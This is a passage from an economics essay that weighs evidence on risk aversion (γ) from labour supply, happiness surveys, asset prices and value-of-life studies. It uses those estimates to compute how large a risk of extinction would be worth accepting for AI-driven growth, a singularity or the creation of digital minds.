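Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, inferred γ from how much people work. Suppose a worker lives on wages alone and the wage rises by 1 percent. An extra hour now buys 1 percent more, which encourages longer hours. But the worker is also richer, so the marginal utility of consumption falls by γ percent. With γ = 1, the two effects cancel and hours stay the same. With γ above 1, people work less as wages rise. If γ were 2 and the burden of the last hour rose with the square of hours worked, a tenfold wage rise would cut hours by 44 percent (own arithmetic).

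Chetty took 33 sets of estimates of how labour supply responds to wages and other income, drawn from natural experiments, life-cycle models and the long decline in working hours over the past century. They implied an average γ of 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78.

People may enjoy or need spending more when they work, so a person with a high γ might keep up her hours as wages rose. Studies of job loss find that consumption falls by less than 10 percent, which limits how strong this link can be. At that limit the average γ rises only to 0.97. A γ above 2 would require people to cut their hours more sharply when wages rise than they do in any of the 33 sets.

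Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated γ by assuming that happiness follows the CRRA formula in household income and controlling for age, sex, education, marriage and employment. They used six surveys in which people rated their happiness or satisfaction with life, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 and about 212,000 observations (own sum). The six estimates lie between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26. People may bunch their answers near the top of a scale, which would make happiness seem to level off too soon, but correcting for this lowered the estimate only to 1.24.

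The agreement among the surveys is impressive, but the way Layard and colleagues trimmed their data matters for AI. They dropped the 5 percent of people whose incomes were furthest above what their characteristics predicted, and the 5 percent furthest below. They found no clear relationship between income and happiness in those groups, which they attributed to temporary incomes and errors in the data. They may be right, but dropping these people removes many of the unusually high incomes.

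They also compared people within the same country and year, so, as they concede, their results don't address the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average happiness in a country often does not rise as the country gets richer. If people enjoy a high income partly because they have more than others, growth that makes everyone richer is worth less than an estimate of 1.26 implies.

### Insurance and asset prices

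Estimates of γ from choices about financial risk vary much more. Layard and colleagues cite one study in which game-show contestants were almost indifferent to risk and another in which insurance customers' choices implied a γ above 10. Explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds requires a γ of 30 or more.

Such numbers are hard to accept as measures of how fast the value of extra consumption falls. A person with γ = 10 would refuse a coin toss that would permanently cut her consumption by 8 percent if she lost, no matter how large the prize for winning (own arithmetic). Chetty concludes from the conflict with labour supply evidence that expected utility theory, which all the AI models use, fails to explain people's choices about risk in many areas.

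Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from consumption and asset returns. The median was 1.26 in economics journals and 17.8 in finance journals. Less precise studies tended to report larger values, as one would expect if researchers kept trying specifications until they got a significant result. After they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers or editors to favour striking results, the average was about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), gives the same averages.

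They also collected 446 values that researchers had assumed in their models. The most common was 10. Many papers justify it by citing Mehra and Prescott, who in 1985 called 10 a reasonable upper bound. Large values are popular in finance partly because they help explain the high return on shares, so their frequency is poor evidence about preferences.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) follows the same custom, setting γ at 4 to study why AI shares are so expensive. (Chen explains in the preface that AI agents wrote the rest of the paper.) In the model, a singularity makes the economy 50 percent larger but can cut the typical household's consumption by a quarter, and investors buy AI shares as partial insurance. With γ = 4, an extra dollar after such a loss is worth 3.2 times as much as it is today. With γ = 1 it is worth only 1.3 times as much (own arithmetic), so the insurance would be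 worth much less. In Jones's formula, γ = 4 would give a singularity cutoff of 1.3 percent. But Chen's utility function has no constant ū, so the paper does not support using its γ for a decision about extinction.

### A test from the value of life

The AI models make a prediction about γ that economists can check. The dollar value of a year of life is v(c) times c. When consumption rises by 1 percent, that value rises by

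γ + 1/v percent

The first part comes from the fall in marginal utility and the second from the rise in utility (own algebra). With v = 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 if γ = 1 and 2.2 if γ = 2. An elasticity below 1 would be inconsistent with any γ of 1 or more.

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, pooled labour-market studies from many countries and estimated that the income elasticity of the VSL is 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere. Costa and Kahn studied the United States from 1940 to 1980 and estimated 1.5 to 1.7, a little below the elasticity of 2 that Hall and Jones took from Costa and Kahn's study and one other.

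The next table lists the values of γ implied by these elasticities, with v at 6. The last column gives the largest one-time risk of death worth taking to get 50 times today's consumption rather than keeping today's living standard forever (own calculation).

| Evidence | Elasticity of the VSL | Implied γ | Risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 65 to 76% |
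| Other countries (Viscusi and Masterman) | about 1 | 0.8 | 48% |
| United States, 1940 to 1980 (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 21 to 27% |
| Hall and Jones's reading of two studies | 2 | 1.8 | 16% |

All of these estimates of γ are below 2, and utility has an upper bound only in the bottom two rows.

The American figures of 0.5 to 0.7 can't hold over a wide range of incomes, however. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, noted that American agencies assumed elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 when incomes grow, and that such values look nonsensical for much poorer populations. If the American VSL is $10 million, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a VSL of $1.4 million in a country with a fiftieth of American consumption, so that a year of life there is worth 44 years of consumption. An elasticity of 2 fails in the opposite direction, giving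 a VSL of $4,000 and making a year of life worth only an eighth of a year's consumption (own arithmetic).

Comparisons between workers at one time probably understate the elasticity. A year's earnings are a noisy measure of lifetime income, and the noise weakens the measured relationship. High earners also differ from low earners in ways that affect how they treat danger. Comparisons over decades probably overstate the elasticity. Americans in 1980 could expect to live longer than in 1940, which raises the VSL even at the same income, and attitudes to dangerous work may have changed for other reasons. Costa and Kahn had only five dates to compare.

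AI would make a whole society richer over time, as long-run growth does, so I would give Costa and Kahn's result more weight than the American cross-section, while treating it as somewhat high. That suggests a γ between about 1 and 1.5, roughly in line with the labour-supply and happiness studies. This is below the values of 2 and 3 behind Jones's cautious results, and in this range small differences in γ change the acceptable risk a great deal. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, warns that every method of estimating how marginal utility changes with income needs strong assumptions. He concludes that analysts who weight costs and benefits by income must choose the weights by judgement, and γ must be chosen the same way here.

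### One number with three jobs

In the models, γ describes how people feel about gambles over consumption, how willing they are to shift consumption from one year to another, and how quickly a year of life gains value as they get richer, but these need not be the same. Elminejad and colleagues restricted their survey to studies that separate the first two, mostly with Epstein-Zin preferences, which have one parameter for risk and another for timing. Work on timing suggests that when the interest rate rises by one percentage point, people's consumption growth rises by only about a third of a point, which implies a γ of 3 under the CRRA formula. For this reason, Elminejad and colleagues decline to recommend log utility (γ = 1), even though their corrected estimate of risk aversion in economics is 1.

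For a sudden jump in consumption followed by a constant standard of living, only the value of life matters. For someone with consumption c, a 1 percent rise is worth a risk of death of 1/v percent. With v = 6, that is about 0.17 percent. A large jump is a series of such small trades, each made at the v that applies by then. Adding them up gives the largest acceptable risk δ*:

1 − δ* = exp(−∫ d ln c / v(c)), from today's consumption to the new level

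This is my own derivation, and it reproduces the earlier results. With γ = 2, v rises almost in proportion to consumption, so each further 1 percent of consumption justifies accepting less risk. The total risk worth accepting, δ*, is therefore only 14 percent even if consumption becomes infinite. If v stayed at 6 forever, each further 1 percent would justify the same risk as the last, and δ* would approach 100 percent as consumption grew.

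Evidence from insurance, share prices and saving therefore has no direct bearing on this gamble. Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how the value of life changes between today's income and the much higher income of a very rich society. The derivation does assume that people regard a 10 percent risk as equivalent to a long series of 1-in-10,000 risks, the kind that wage studies measure. The insurance evidence is one reason to doubt that assumption.

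Timing matters again if the gains come gradually. Suppose γ = 1.4 governs the value of life, while a separate parameter of 3 governs people's dislike of uneven consumption over time. With Jones's discounting, growth of 10 percent a year is worth as much as a one-off rise to 3.3 times today's consumption, and ordinary 2 percent growth is worth a rise to 1.7 times. The cutoff for 10 percent growth is 6.6 percent, compared with 12.4 percent if 1.4 governed both and 1.9 percent if 3 did. For a singularity, where nobody has to wait, separating the parameters hardly changes the cutoff, which is 24 percent instead of 21 (own calculation).

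Believing that people strongly prefer steady consumption is therefore a reason to be cautious about fast growth, but not about a singularity.

### Fifty times richer

Even a perfect estimate of γ at today's incomes would cover only a narrow range of incomes. An article on weighting costs and benefits by income, published by Equitable Growth (2025), a research centre in Washington, applies its weights only between about $14,000 and $140,000 a year, adjusted for household size, which includes about 85 percent of American households. According to the article, economists know little about the marginal utility of income outside this range. The weights fall from 5 at the bottom to 0.2 at the top, which implies a γ of 1.4 (own arithmetic).

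In Jones's first model with log utility, consumption reaches $2.2 million a year. The next table assumes γ = 1.4 for consumption up to $140,000 and three different utility curves above that, which we could not distinguish using today's data. For each curve, it shows the largest risk worth taking when the alternative is keeping today's living standard forever (own calculation, starting from $40,000 and v = 6).

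| Above $140,000 | 50 times today's consumption | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| γ falls to 1 | 30% | any risk short of certainty |
| γ stays at 1.4 | 25% | 29% |
| γ rises to 3 | 18% | 18% |

For a very large but finite gain in consumption, the cutoffs are between 18 and 30 percent, because much of the benefit comes at consumption levels people already know. For infinite consumption, the cutoff depends entirely on the part of the utility curve that nobody has observed. The cutoffs for a singularity are therefore much less reliable than those for rapid growth, even though the formula gives both with equal precision.

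Economists can examine a 50-fold range of average incomes only by comparing rich countries with the poorest ones, and the formula fits that range badly. If v is 6 for Americans and, as Rosen argued, at least 1 at a fiftieth of their consumption, a single γ covering the whole range can't exceed about 1.08 (own calculation). So if γ is 1.4 or 2 in rich countries, it must change with income. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* supports this, using surveys of what people would pay for safety, and finds that the elasticity differs between richer and poorer countries. If γ varies across today's incomes, there is little reason to expect it to stay constant at higher ones.

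Some people already consume 50 times the American average, so the formula also predicts how much they would give up to avoid a risk of death. An average American would give up about $24 a year for life to avoid a one-time 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which is roughly the risk an American faces on the roads in a year. A person who consumes $2 million a year would give up about $70,000 a year with γ = 2, and about $2,000 with log utility (my arithmetic). I know of no study that measures this. But rich people travel by road, ski and fly in helicopters, and I find it hard to believe they would give up $70,000 a year to avoid a danger of that size. If they wouldn't, v rises more slowly at high incomes than γ = 2 implies, and a higher risk is worth taking for great wealth.

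### New goods

A 50-fold rise in consumption could mean 50 times as much of the things people buy now. It could also mean things that don't exist yet. Trammell's suggestion that new products raise the ceiling on utility fits into the formula quite easily. Suppose people spread their consumption evenly over M kinds of goods, each of which stops adding much utility when they have plenty of it. Utility is then

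u = M · f(c/M)

where f is bounded. More of the same goods brings utility close to the ceiling, and more kinds of goods raise the ceiling in proportion.

With γ = 2 and M set to 1 today, a 50-fold rise in consumption without any new goods justifies a risk of 14 percent. The figure is 22 percent if variety also rises by a tenth, and 57 percent if variety doubles (own calculation). This probably overstates the benefit of new products, which in the formula raise the value of everything in a person's life, including friendship and sleep.

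In this formula v depends only on c/M, so if variety had always grown as fast as consumption, v would never have changed and the VSL would have risen in proportion to income. Costa and Kahn found that it rose 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as income. On this reading, new goods have at most partly offset people's growing satiation with old ones. Full offsetting would also imply that a year of life has become 18 times as good since 1870, because American income has grown 18-fold, which few people would say.

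Partial offsetting is quite possible, though, and it complicates the labour-supply evidence. Chetty counts the past century's small decline in working hours as evidence for a low γ. But people may have kept working because there was always something new to buy, in which case γ for any fixed list of goods is higher than his estimates. If AI only made existing goods cheaper, a society would then reach its ceiling sooner than the history of growth suggests, but not if AI invented new goods as quickly as it increased production.

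The case for a firm ceiling on utility rests on human limits that new products don't change. A day has 24 hours, and a person can attend to only a few things at once. A better film replaces another film in the same evening. Some of what people want is inherently scarce, such as high status or the best view in a city, and growth can't give everyone more of it. These limits make it unlikely that pleasure could rise forever with spending. They don't show that the ceiling is only 17 percent above the utility of an average American life today, the limit that γ = 2 implies. With γ = 1.26, the ceiling is 64 percent above today's level, and a 50-fold rise in consumption would close only about two thirds of that gap (own arithmetic).

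### Minds that are not bound by one person's ceiling

All of this applies to people with needs roughly like ours. If AI makes it possible to run minds on computers, a society could spend its extra wealth on creating more minds instead of making existing people richer. harsimony's model lets AI speed up population growth at a given level of consumption. One could also ask how many minds a planner would create from a fixed amount of resources.

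Suppose total consumption is C and a planner can divide it among any number of minds N, each with Jones's utility function. Adding one more mind gains u(c) but takes c from the others, which lowers their total utility by u′(c)·c. Total welfare is highest when the two are equal, which means v(c) = 1. With γ = 2, each mind then consumes two sevenths of today's American average, about $11,400 a year, and has 3.5 units of utility instead of 6. There are 3.5 times as many minds, so total welfare is about twice as high as if today's population shared the same resources (own derivation).

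Above that point, the number of minds and total welfare both rise in proportion to resources, with no ceiling. Compared with today's population and living standard, a tenfold rise in resources would justify a 95 percent risk of extinction, even though each mind's utility is bounded.

It is uncertain whether digital minds would have any welfare. The result also comes from total utilitarianism, which many people reject because it favours large numbers of poorer lives over smaller numbers of better ones. A planner who counts only people alive today, as in Bostrom's model, gains nothing from the extra minds.

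Even that planner might not be bound by the ceiling if living people could move to a faster medium. Jones's formula limits the utility of a year of experience. A mind that ran ten times as fast would experience ten years in each calendar year, and so get ten times the utility at the same quality of life. Like a longer lifespan, the speed-up adds experience instead of consumption, so γ does not limit the gain. This applies only if people could survive the move, which economics can't determine.

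Digital minds would also change what the planner loses. The models give extinction a utility of zero, which assumes that nothing of value survives humanity. If the AI systems that replaced people had lives worth half as much in total as the human future they destroyed, the cutoff for every gamble would double, from 7 to 14 percent for a singularity with γ = 2 (own arithmetic). This doubling depends on a claim about machine welfare that nobody yet knows how to test.
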